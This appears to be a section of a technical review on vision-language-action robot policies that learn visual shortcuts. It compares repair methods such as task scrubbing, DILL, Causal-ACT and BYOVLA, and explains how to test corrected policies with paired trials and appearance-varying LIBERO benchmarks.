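Takeovers can take a lot of human effort. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold a box and hang up a jacket, and collected 60 successful corrected runs per task in each of two rounds. An engineering team can supervise 120 runs per task, but few owners would do so to fix one fault.

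### Choosing a method

| Method | What the person provides | What else it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a demonstration (DFA) | One demonstration and a judgement that the concept is irrelevant | An image or video editor | The same movement works for every value, as with colour |
| Removing demonstrations (CUPID) | Success or failure labels for about 25 runs | The original data and as much computing as training | The right behaviour is in the data but is too rare |
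| New demonstrations | A few recordings with the cue and the right action separated | The real objects | The feature never varied, or objects differ physically |
| Takeovers | Supervision and corrections in scenes where the cue misleads | A safe way to take control | The robot chooses the right object but handles it badly |
| Takeovers with a stated reason (OopsieRecover) | Three to eight corrections with a sentence each | Depth images, object tracking and predicted motion | The fault is spatial, such as a collision |

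The methods can also be combined. An owner with a glass mug would do best to demonstrate with the real mug in several places on the counter, since only a real recording contains the right grip. A program could then make copies of these demonstrations with different colours and backgrounds, since the same grip still works. The manufacturer could add the old recordings of ceramic and metal mugs unaltered, so that the policy keeps a suitable grip for each.

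The neighbour with a red mug and a blue one needs different data. In these recordings, both mugs are on the table, and the person sometimes asks for the red one and sometimes for the blue. The mugs change places between recordings.

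## When automatic methods can take the person's place

Every repair described so far needs someone's time, if only to say whether a run succeeded. A manufacturer could avoid that by training a policy that never learns the shortcut, and every owner would get the improvement at once. This may be possible even with flawed data, because the data alone do not determine whether a policy takes a shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* compares VLAs trained on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, as in the experiments by Xing and colleagues. After the angles were swapped, π0 and π0.5 nearly always did the task paired with that angle in training. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, although it completed the right task in only 10% of runs when the angles were furthest apart.

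An automatic method still depends on a decision about which parts of a scene do not matter. In DFA, the owner makes that decision. The methods below take it from a designer, the demonstrations, the instruction or a vision-language model. They all apply to policies that use camera images, and all except the image-editing methods are applied during training.

### Training against the shortcut

The same paper introduces the action margin, which measures how prone a policy is to a shortcut without running it. Suppose the recordings of tasks A and B differ in some cue, such as camera angle. The team gives the policy the first image of each recording with its own instruction, and averages the internal numbers from which the policy computes its actions. This produces one typical point for each task. They then pair images from B with the instruction for A, which produces a new point h. The margin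 is

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

Here c_task is the typical point for the instructed task, c_cue is the typical point for the task the images came from, and the double bars stand for distance. The margin is −1 if h is at c_task and 1 if h is at c_cue. If h is a quarter of the way from c_cue to c_task, the margin is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the policy leans towards the shortcut.

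Ranking the 21 combinations of seven models and three sizes of camera change by margin gave nearly the same order as ranking them by measured shortcut rate (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83). Computing the margin requires only recordings the developer already has. However, images from two tasks may differ in many ways, so a high margin shows that some visual feature overrides the instruction, but not which one.

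The team uses *task scrubbing* to weaken the shortcut. They attach a small classifier that predicts which task a recording shows from the policy's image features. Training improves the classifier, but the gradient is reversed when it passes from the classifier into the image network. This changes the image features to make the classifier fail. A weight w sets the strength of this effect relative to learning the demonstrated actions.

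Scrubbing leaves the cue in the image features, and simple classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. But those features keep shifting while the policy is learning, which makes them an unreliable guide to the task, so the policy comes to rely on the instruction instead.

| Misleading cue | Policy | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut taken | Success, training pairings |
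|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle (simulation) | π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| Camera angle (simulation) | π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| Background (simulation) | π0 | 0% → 62% | 100% → 0% | 94% → 85% |
| Background (simulation) | π0.5 | 0% → 39% | 100% → 39% | 97% → 57% |
| Cup colour and background (physical robot) | SmolVLA | 47.5% → 92.5% | 27.5% → 0% | 100% → 97.5% |

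With the camera cue, scrubbing worked in two of three π0.5 training runs, but in the third the policy still took the shortcut about 90% of the time, a difference hidden by the averages. The physical tests used only one trained policy per condition. In training, purple cups had always gone to the left and green cups to the right. With cup colour as the only cue, SmolVLA took no shortcut even before scrubbing, though its success on the swapped pairings still rose from 77.5% to 95% after scrubbing.

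The team chose w separately for each model and test, partly based on success on the swapped pairings, with values from 0.175 to 12. A manufacturer who does not know which cue to swap has no established way to choose w. The table therefore shows how well scrubbing can work when someone has already identified the cue.

Scrubbing needs no list of irrelevant features, only a label for the task in each recording. It pushes the network to obscure anything in the image that reveals the task, which is appropriate when a cup's colour should not determine where it goes. But if recordings of "get the blue mug" usually show only a blue mug, and recordings of "get the red mug" only a red one, colour reveals the task, and scrubbing pushes the network to obscure the property that the instruction names. Scrubbing lowered π0.5's success on familiar pairings, although the paper does not trace the loss to any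 particular feature. All the tests involved only two tasks at a time.

### Training with a list of irrelevant changes

DILL, the method in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, starts from a designer's list of irrelevant changes. The list covers viewpoint, background textures, lighting, colour, sensor noise and image defects such as blur. A program applies these changes to clips from about 158,000 recordings, and two video networks learn from the results. The task network learns to give similar outputs for the same clip with different changes. The domain network learns to give similar outputs for different clips with the same change. Each minimises

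L = −(1/B) Σᵢ log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/τ)]

where zᵢ and zᵢ⁺ are the outputs for a matching pair of clips, sim measures their similarity, B is the number of pairs and τ is a constant. The loss is low when each clip's output is closer to its partner's than to the others'. Another term discourages correlation between the two networks' outputs.

The policy then learns to use the current image and the instruction to predict what the task network would output for the next few moments. It also forms a description of the present that training pushes to be uncorrelated with the domain network's output. It computes its actions from the prediction and this description. The robot needs neither video network after training.

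The researchers tested versions of DILL in simulation, again pairing each group of tasks with one range of camera angles and then swapping the angles.

| Training | Success, swapped pairings | Shortcut taken | Success, training pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 0% | 73% | 68% |
| Ordinary imitation, with the altered clips added | 2% | 69% | 82% |
| Predicting ordinary video features | 0% | 65% | 76% |
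| DILL without prediction | 62% | 3% | 50% |
| Full DILL | 58% | 5% | 66% |

Separating appearance from task accounted for nearly all of the reduction in shortcut use. Prediction mainly restored performance on the familiar pairings. The altered clips alone hardly helped, probably because they came from other datasets and each task in the test data was still tied to its own camera angle.

On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered simulated scenes, DILL succeeded in an average of 69.1% of runs across four kinds of visual change, 11.4 percentage points more than the strongest baseline, OpenVLA-OFT. This lead comes entirely from two of the four kinds of change.

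| Change | DILL | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Sensor noise | 68.7% | 49.9% |
| Lighting | 69.4% | 76.8% |
| Background | 70.0% | 93.6% |
| Reworded instructions | 2.9% | 70.5% |

Across the benchmark's seven categories of change, the unweighted average is 50.8% for DILL and 58.5% for OpenVLA-OFT (the paper gives 55.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, apparently from a weighted average). The result for reworded instructions is a serious weakness in a household robot, because its owner will not know the phrases used in training.

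DILL did better on a physical arm. In one task, every demonstration with a red target came from the left camera and every one with a blue target from the right. With the cameras swapped, a policy trained the ordinary way followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials, and one trained with DILL did so in 80.2%. In three other tasks, DILL raised success from 48.3% to 83.8% under the kinds of change on the designers' list, and from 64.0% to 82.0% under changes not on it, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds. The policies therefore learned to ignore somewhat more than the listed changes.

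A list of things to ignore can't prevent over-correction by itself, because a policy that ignored the whole image would satisfy it. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) adds a list of things to react to when fine-tuning VLAs through trial and error. The policy should act the same when distractors disappear or the background changes, and differently when the target object moves. In the paper's examples, the target's own colour is on neither list.

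### Restricting how vision reaches the actions

*Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut* (Lin, Shailesh and colleagues, 2026) does not use a list. Its method, Latent Interface Training, first trains the action-generating part of the policy without images, so that part cannot learn a visual shortcut. It receives the instruction, the robot's current state and a goal of eight numbers, which give the gripper's position, orientation and finger positions at the end of a short demonstrated movement. It learns to produce the movement that reaches this goal.

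In the second stage, the policy no longer receives the goal and has to work it out from the images. Visual information can reach the action part only through 100 learned vectors, which collect what they need from the images and the instruction. The loss is

L = L_action + 0.3 L_pose

L_pose is the squared error of a small network that reconstructs the eight goal numbers from these vectors. Minimizing it pushes the vectors to encode where the gripper should end up.

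Over all seven categories of LIBERO-Plus, this raised success by 3.87 to 10.70 percentage points in four models. The largest gain was for π0.5, from 69.0% to 79.7%. The restriction itself helped, since success with the VLA MolmoAct2 fell from 71.9% to 67.7% when the team also gave the action part direct access to the image features.

The results from physical trials are less clear. With changed lighting, MolmoAct2 succeeded in 21 of 30 trials after the new training, compared with 16 after ordinary training. But one task, moving an egg from a pan to a bowl, rose from 3 successes in 10 trials to 9, while the other two tasks together had one fewer success. A single task also accounts for more than the whole gain with distractors and with fewer cameras. Success under familiar conditions rose too, from 74.7% to 88.0%, so the robot may have become better at particular movements rather than less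 dependent on appearance.

The eight numbers define what information the vectors should contain, but not which object it should come from. As with CIVIL's second encoder, that information could come from a bowl that always stood beside the cup just as well as from the cup. The other two papers tested a cue paired with a task, but Lin and colleagues did not. In their example paths, though, their policy changes direction when the instruction changes and the scene stays the same, while the ordinary policy continues towards the old goal.

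### Finding the causes from starting states or rewards

De Haan and colleagues needed an expert's answers or a reward to choose among possible causes. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both by randomising the starting state of each demonstration. The method keeps a feature only if some property of the starting state is statistically linked both to that feature and to the expert's actions soon afterwards. For example, if a mug's position and colour vary independently and the expert ignores colour, only the position will be linked to where the expert reaches, so the method masks colour.

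Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on two simulated control tasks in which the misleading feature was a display of the previous action. The masked policies did much better than ordinary imitation and nearly as well as policies from which a person had removed the display by hand. Pfrommer and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and under their assumptions, the program will not mask a feature that influenced the expert. This guarantee prevents over-correction only for owners who want what the expert wanted. Like de Haan and colleagues' method, their method also needs each feature to describe only one thing.

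Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that such separate features are unnecessary. Their system, Causal-ACT, randomly masks 153,600 image features during training, then tests masks in simulation and keeps the one with the highest task reward. They trained a two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one gripper to the other while six irrelevant cubes stood in fixed places.

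| Training | Success with the irrelevant cubes removed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 23% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the chosen mask | 82% |
| Demonstrations with one to six irrelevant cubes, varied evenly | 91% |

Some of the gain came from training with missing features, since even a random mask doubled the success rate. Varying the irrelevant cubes worked slightly better than searching for causes, but required more diverse demonstrations. The reward can distinguish the right mask from others only if the trial runs include scenes where the irrelevant cubes have moved or are missing. If the cubes stay in place, a mask that keeps them can score as well as the right one.

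### Editing the image during use

A program can also alter the images a deployed policy receives without changing the policy. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA, which does this. GPT-4o lists the regions of the first camera image that are irrelevant to the task. The program then blurs each listed object or adds noise to each listed background region, and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes. If the change exceeds about 2 mm for an object or 1 mm for a background, the program paints the object out of the image or recolours the background.

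BYOVLA edits an image region only if the policy depends on it and GPT-4o labels it irrelevant to the task. DFA uses the same two criteria, but the robot's owner judges relevance instead of GPT-4o.

The researchers tested two VLAs on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. Distractions lowered success by up to 40%, and BYOVLA raised it by 20–40%. It was important to edit only the regions the policy was sensitive to, because image editors leave visible faults. In one scene, painting out a towel, an orange and a doughnut let the robot place a carrot on a plate. When the program also painted out a knife and a cup that had little effect on the policy, the robot failed. Only the robot moved in these scenes, so the tests do not show how well the method works in a kitchen where people are moving things.

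*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the instruction to determine what stays in the image. For "put spoon on towel", the program keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot, and paints out anything on a list of possible clutter, such as spatulas and forks. If the vision system mistakes a spatula for the spoon, the program compares the system's confidence in the two names. An object identified as a spoon with confidence 0.6 and a spatula with confidence 0.9 gets a negative score, so the program selects the real spoon.

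In simulation with 18 similar-looking distractors, painting out the distractors raised π0's success from 43.0% to 77.5%. But when the task was to put a carrot on a plate, policies consistently did worse with the editing. Song and colleagues suggest that some clutter helped because it made the scene look more like the training data. *IA-VLA* (2025) warns that painting out duplicates of the target can also make an instruction meaningless. For example, a robot told to take the leftmost cup needs to see the other cups.

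None of these editors would help with a glass mug, because the mug is the target and has to stay in the image. Hancock and colleagues mention an earlier method that paints a familiar object over an unfamiliar target. That method might make the glass mug look ceramic, but the policy would then grip it like a ceramic one.

### A new background and a coloured mug

| Method | What it treats as irrelevant | Who or what decides |
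|---|---|---|
| Task scrubbing | Whatever in the image reveals the task | The task labels |
| DILL | Changes on a list, including background and colour | The designers |
| Latent Interface Training | Whatever does not help predict where the gripper ends up | The demonstrations |
| Initial-state interventions | Features with no link to the expert's actions | The expert |
| Causal-ACT | Features the policy does better without | Whoever defines the reward |
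| BYOVLA | Regions unrelated to the task | A vision-language model |
| Song and colleagues' editor | Listed objects that the instruction does not name | The instruction and a designer's list |

A designer can usually decide in advance that the background does not matter. Few owners want their robot to behave differently after they repaint the kitchen, so asking each one would waste their time. Training can also produce this robustness. OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.6% with changed backgrounds without any of these methods, and scrubbing stopped π0 from taking the shortcut even when background and task had always appeared together. π0 still failed in 38% of the runs with swapped backgrounds, so someone would have to find the remaining causes.

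However, the DILL paper acknowledges that a background can be part of a task. If an owner wants cups on the blue place mat, a program that replaces the table's texture might also replace the mat.

Colour and material are harder to handle automatically because owners have different preferences, as in the example of the neighbour with a red mug and a blue one. Two owners who ask a robot to clear the table may also disagree about whether it should touch the crystal. A designer, an expert demonstrator or a reward can represent only one of these preferences.

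A supporter of automatic methods could reply that the neighbour only has to say "get the blue mug". Some evidence supports this. DILL lists colour as an irrelevant change, yet its policy still distinguished red targets from blue ones in most of the physical trials. The later demonstrations had matched each colour to an instruction, so the policy kept the information it needed. Song and colleagues also tested "put spoon with green handle on towel" among spoons of other colours. With four of these distractors, success rose from 57% to 73% when their program edited the image. Success was 87% with no distractors, so telling the spoons apart probably remained a problem.

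A policy also has to follow a full instruction when people phrase it in their own words. A policy that is robust to changes in appearance may still fail at this, as DILL did when it scored 2.9% with reworded instructions. Latent Interface Training raised π0.5's score on such instructions from 52.2% to 71.5% but slightly lowered MolmoAct2's.

There is less evidence that automatic methods can replace a person's common sense. GPT-4o's judgements were good enough for BYOVLA, but they were easy ones, such as that a doughnut doesn't matter when placing a carrot on a plate. *StageCraft* (2026), in which a robot moves distractors away before starting a task, found that vision-language models gave inconsistent and inaccurate answers to open-ended questions about how to help a policy in a cluttered scene. When given ten recorded episodes to reason from, the system raised success by an average of 40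 points on three physical tasks. This result concerns which objects confuse a robot, not what its owner wants, and none of these experiments included users who disagreed about colour or material.

The reply is probably right for most requests, because when only one object fits the instruction, the robot does not need to know whether the object's colour matters. If the neighbour says "get my mug" and there are two on the table, the robot can detect that both fit and ask which one. But when an owner says "clear the table" and does not think to mention the crystal, the robot has no sign that it should ask. The owner will have to correct it after seeing it pick up a glass.

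## Checking the corrected policy

One successful run with the mug that the robot failed on before is weak evidence that a repair worked, because the old policy might also have succeeded on that try. The repair may also have made the robot worse at something it used to do well. To check both, someone has to run the old and new policies in the same scenes, drawn from four groups. The examples in the table are for a robot that learned with red mugs, failed on a blue one, and then learned from copies of a demonstration in many colours.

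| Test scenes | Example | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| New values of the corrected cue | Mugs in colours that the copies included, and in colours they left out | With included colours, the repair did not work. With left-out colours only, the policy learned a list of colours instead of learning to ignore colour |
| Tasks in which the cue matters | "Get the green bowl", with a red bowl beside it | Over-correction |
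| Scenes the old policy handled | The red mug; unrelated tasks such as closing a drawer | Forgetting |
| Cues nobody corrected | A new table, a moved camera, a missing bowl | The policy depends on some other cue |

DFA's copies cover every value of the concept, so they leave no new colours for testing unless someone holds a few back.

The tester should also move the mug. All the copies of a single demonstration show it in one place, so a policy can fit them by repeating the recorded movement without looking at the mug. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behavior in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene and told the robot to pick it up, the arm still made the grasping motion at the bottle's usual spot. A policy like this would pass a test with a blue mug in the old position.

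A repair can also leave the policy's existing dependence on another cue in place, or create a new one. If every copy shows the mug on the same place mat, the policy may learn to find the mug by the mat. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) trained a small policy on simulated demonstrations in which they varied object positions, surfaces, surroundings and wording, but not the objects' colours or textures. On one set of ten long tasks, the policy succeeded in 95% of runs with the original objects and 45% with altered ones. If the old policy fails in the same scenes, the dependence was there before the repair.

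### Asking for the green bowl

Suppose the repair makes the robot ignore colour, so it passes every test with new colours. If its owner puts a red bowl and a green bowl on the table and asks for the green one, the robot will pick it up only about half the time.

A success rate of 50% could be mistaken for a sign of clumsy grasping, so the tester should record which bowl the arm went for. *When Listening Becomes Easier* counts a run as a shortcut if the gripper is closer to the wrong bowl when it first closes. The bowls should also change places between runs, because otherwise a policy that always reaches to the left could score 100%.

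Adding bowls makes guessing easier to detect. With two bowls, a policy that picks at random has a 5.5% chance of picking the right one at least eight times in ten trials. With four bowls, only one of them green, it has a 2% chance of picking the green one at least six times in ten.

Over-correction can follow from a mistaken answer. When a feature mattered, participants in DFA's study recognised it only 79% of the time. A correct answer can also lead to over-correction. An owner may truthfully say that colour doesn't matter for "get my mug", but the policy uses the same weights for every instruction, so fine-tuning may weaken its response to colour in all of them. The tests should therefore include other objects and requests. FLEX did something similar by scoring each edited feature list on all five stages of a sequence, including those already past.

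A failure with the green bowl shows over-correction only if the old policy could do the task, and many policies could not. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took scenes in which policies could pick up the alphabet soup and told them to pick up the tomato sauce instead. The policies' success rate dropped nearly to zero, and they tended to carry out the original task.

### Forgetting after fine-tuning

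Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations can also change weights that the policy needs for other tasks. *When Listening Becomes Easier* cites earlier findings that broad fine-tuning can degrade what a VLA learned from images and text before it was trained on robots. According to the same paper, freezing the part of the network trained on images and text does not generally help and can lower success on the robot tasks. These findings concern turning a general model into a robot policy, which is a much larger change than repairing an existing one.

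Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on a large dataset causes little forgetting. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations in altered scenes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) later measured a 92.1% success rate on unaltered tasks, compared with 92.5% for a similar version without this training. But 20,000 varied demonstrations may preserve old skills much better than one demonstration with 80 recoloured copies. Peng and colleagues tested their fine-tuned policies only on tasks that fitted the user's new aim, so DFA's results do not show how much a small repair makes a policy forget.

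A test for forgetting can mislead if it compares the new policy's results with the old policy's earlier successes. Suppose the tester collects 20 scenes in which the old policy succeeded once, and its true success rate in such scenes is 90%. If run again, the old policy would fail in about two of them. A new policy with the same ability would also fail in about two, which would look like forgetting. Running both policies afresh avoids this error. If the tester instead collects scenes in which the old policy failed once, the new policy may look better by luck.

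### Comparing runs in pairs

To measure how much the policy depends on colour, the tester can set up pairs of scenes that differ only in the colour of a mug. The robot reaches for a red mug in one scene and a blue mug in the same position in the other. Here is one possible set of results for 20 pairs, before and after a repair.

| Result of the pair | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
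| Success with both colours | 9 | 12 |
| Success only with red, the familiar colour | 8 | 4 |
| Success only with blue, the changed colour | 1 | 1 |
| Success with neither | 2 | 3 |

Only the split pairs, those with different outcomes for red and blue, give evidence about the effect of colour. If colour made no difference, each split pair would be as likely to favour red as blue, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test calculates how often coin tosses would give a result at least as uneven as the one observed. Before the repair there were nine split pairs. Nine tosses have 512 possible sequences, and in 10 of them at most one toss favours blue. Including the 10 sequences in which at most one favours red gives p = 20/512, or about 0.04. After the repair there were five split pairs, and the same calculation gives p = 12/32, or about 0.38.

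A significant difference before the repair and a non-significant one after it do not prove that the repair worked. After the repair, the robot still succeeded with 16 red mugs and 13 blue ones, a gap of 15 percentage points. The approximate 95% interval for this gap runs from 7 points in favour of blue to 35 in favour of red. The gap before the repair was 35 points, so the data are consistent with no change.

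Testing the repair itself requires comparing the old and new policies on the blue mugs, where successes rose from 10 to 13. Even if the new policy succeeded in every trial where the old one had, only three pairs of trials would differ in outcome, all in the new policy's favour, and p would be 0.25.

Each pair has to match as closely as possible. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a benchmark in which something changes during the run, keeps the task, starting state, random seed and all actions before the change the same in both runs of a pair. With a physical robot, the tester can mark the mug's position on the table and alternate which colour goes first, so that fading daylight does not put one colour at a disadvantage. Some pairs will still split by chance. A policy that succeeds in 65% of runs whatever the colour would split about nine pairs in 20, so the sign that a policy depends on colour is how strongly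 the splits favour one colour, not how many there are.

### What ten or twenty trials can show

Researchers often run only ten or twenty trials per condition on a physical robot. The McNemar test cannot give p below 0.05 unless the robot succeeds with one colour and fails with the other in at least six pairs of trials. If there are exactly six such pairs, the robot must succeed with the same colour in all of them. In a test with ten pairs, the success rate would have to fall by at least 60 percentage points to reach p below 0.05.

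Twenty pairs can still be too few to detect a dependence on colour reliably. Suppose a change of colour turns success into failure in 25% of pairs and failure into success in 5%, lowering the success rate by 20 percentage points. A test with 20 pairs would detect this dependence only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 60 pairs.

It is more useful to ask how much dependence the results still allow. If none of ten pairs succeeds only with red, the long-run rate of such pairs could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With twenty pairs the limit is 14%, and bringing it below 5% takes 59 pairs with no such failure. The tester should set an acceptable limit before running the test, since almost any dependence can be "not significant" if the test is small enough.

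Larger tests are easier to run in simulation. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new training method with a baseline on 1,506 altered tasks. For one version of the policy, 71 tasks with a changed camera succeeded only with the new method and 9 only with the baseline, a much larger difference than chance would produce. For another version, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

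Testing many cues raises the chance of a false alarm. *Homeward* (2026) compared two ways of rendering the same simulated episodes in twelve settings and found a significant difference in one, with success rates of 73.5% and 78.0%. If the twelve tests were independent, chance would produce at least one significant difference 46% of the time. A tester who finds one suspicious cue among a dozen should repeat that test with new pairs.

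### Benchmarks that vary appearance

Several benchmarks alter LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks, on which leading policies now succeed in well over 90% of runs. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks. It uses 950 textures for walls and work surfaces, changes the colour and direction of the light, and moves the camera up to twice as far away. It does not recolour the object the robot has to pick up, but LIBERO-PRO changes that object's colour, texture and size.

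*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs every altered run with an unaltered one and applies each change at three strengths. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, changes can take effect before or during a run.

| Benchmark | What it varies | Success with these changes |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Surfaces, lighting, camera, image noise, object layout, the robot's starting pose, wording | 76–88% for several policies from 2026 |
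| LIBERO-PRO | Object appearance, positions, wording, the task, surroundings | 53% for π0.5, 72–73% for RageVLA |
| LIBERO-MOR | 22 changes to images, instructions, joint readings, commands and scenes | 40–63% for seven policies (79–97% without changes) |
| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | 22 changes before a run and 20 during it | 34–71% and 35–82% for 17 policies (64–99% without changes) |

On LIBERO-Plus, *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5% for a policy that had not trained on altered scenes, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for another. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the highest total, 87.8%, about two points above π0.5. This total is hard to reconcile with the policy's scores in four of the seven categories: 60.9% for camera changes, 58.4% for layout, 86.8% for lighting and 94.1% for background. If the categories were equally large, perfect scores in the other three would raise the average to only 86%.

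A policy with a higher overall score can still do worse on some kinds of visual change. The policy in *X-World* (2026) scored 76.5% overall, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, but it scored lower than OpenVLA-OFT with changed cameras and backgrounds, and 16 points lower with image noise. The result also depends on the baseline. DILL averaged 69.1% on four kinds of visual change, which beat OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, but OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera averages 78.6%.

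A benchmark result can also mislead if the policy was trained on the same kinds of change that the benchmark tests. Training on Fei and colleagues' altered demonstrations raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% for camera changes. But on the changes that LIBERO-Pro2.0 makes before a run, the same policy averaged 59.2%, and the comparable version without this training averaged 59.3%. With LIBERO-Pro2.0's own camera change, the policy trained on the altered demonstrations failed every run on one of the four sets of tasks. A correction can appear to work equally well if the same program generates both the training copies and the test scenes.

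LIBERO-PRO's results show why the tester should move the mug. With altered objects in their usual places, π0.5 succeeded in 92–98% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. When objects swapped places, its success rate fell to 8–38%. Singh and Kanjilal explain that when only an object's appearance changes, a policy can still succeed by replaying a familiar trajectory. To check that their own policy used the objects' positions, they gave it the positions of other objects and left the images unchanged. Its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

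### Faults in the tests themselves

Some benchmark failures come from the testing software. LIBERO-PRO can give a scene a new goal, but the usual software takes the instruction from a file name that still describes the old goal. π0.5 scored about 1% on such tasks in the published ranking. Singh and Kanjilal cite an informal re-evaluation in which the model reached 26% when it received the new instruction.

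*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports 45.0% on tests with new goals or swapped positions, compared with 11.0% for π0.5. The wrong instructions may account for part of this lead. For swapped positions alone, where the instruction stays the same, the averages are about 42% and 21%.

*Homeward* describes a similar fault in LIBERO-Plus. The software released with the benchmark adds parts of the file name, such as "view 0 0 100", to the instruction, so the original test changed both the camera and the instruction. With this extra text, π0 succeeded in 14.8% of the tasks with changed cameras, close to the 13.8% that Fei and colleagues reported. With a clean instruction, it succeeded in 68.0%. Most of what looked like dependence on the camera was apparently a reaction to the extra text.

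A test scene can also make the task impossible. Singh and Kanjilal found that LIBERO-PRO's largest displacement in one direction puts the target out of the arm's reach in five of ten tasks. Impossible tasks may also explain a result in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, where combining two changes that π0.5 handled separately in 70.0% and 92.5% of runs lowered its success to 12.5%. All five policies tested scored between 9% and 13%, or about one in eight, and the benchmark has eight test tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them impossible. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents the drop as evidence that robustness to single changes does not carry over to combinations, but Fei and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran 2,000 trials for each pair of changes and found that OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than the separate effects would predict.

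### What simulated variation misses

These benchmarks mostly change appearance in ways that don't affect the correct action. LIBERO-PRO, for example, treats an object's colour, texture and size as non-essential. A policy that ignored colour would do well on such a test, so the benchmarks need added tasks to detect over-correction.

The result also depends on how strong the change is. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 kept 67% of its normal success with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and 0.5% with strong blur. A test with only mild blur would have missed most of this drop.

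Simulated recolouring also leaves out the physical differences between real mugs. RageVLA has so far worked only in simulation, where it learned to locate objects using the simulator's labels. Its detector recognises only LIBERO's objects, so it could not locate an unfamiliar mug in a kitchen.

The manufacturer can use simulation to run hundreds of paired trials that vary the background, lighting or camera position, and to check that the robot has kept its old skills. An owner has time for only a few trials, so it is better to use those to test their own mugs, including one that the repair did not use, and requests in which colour or material determines which object the robot should bring.
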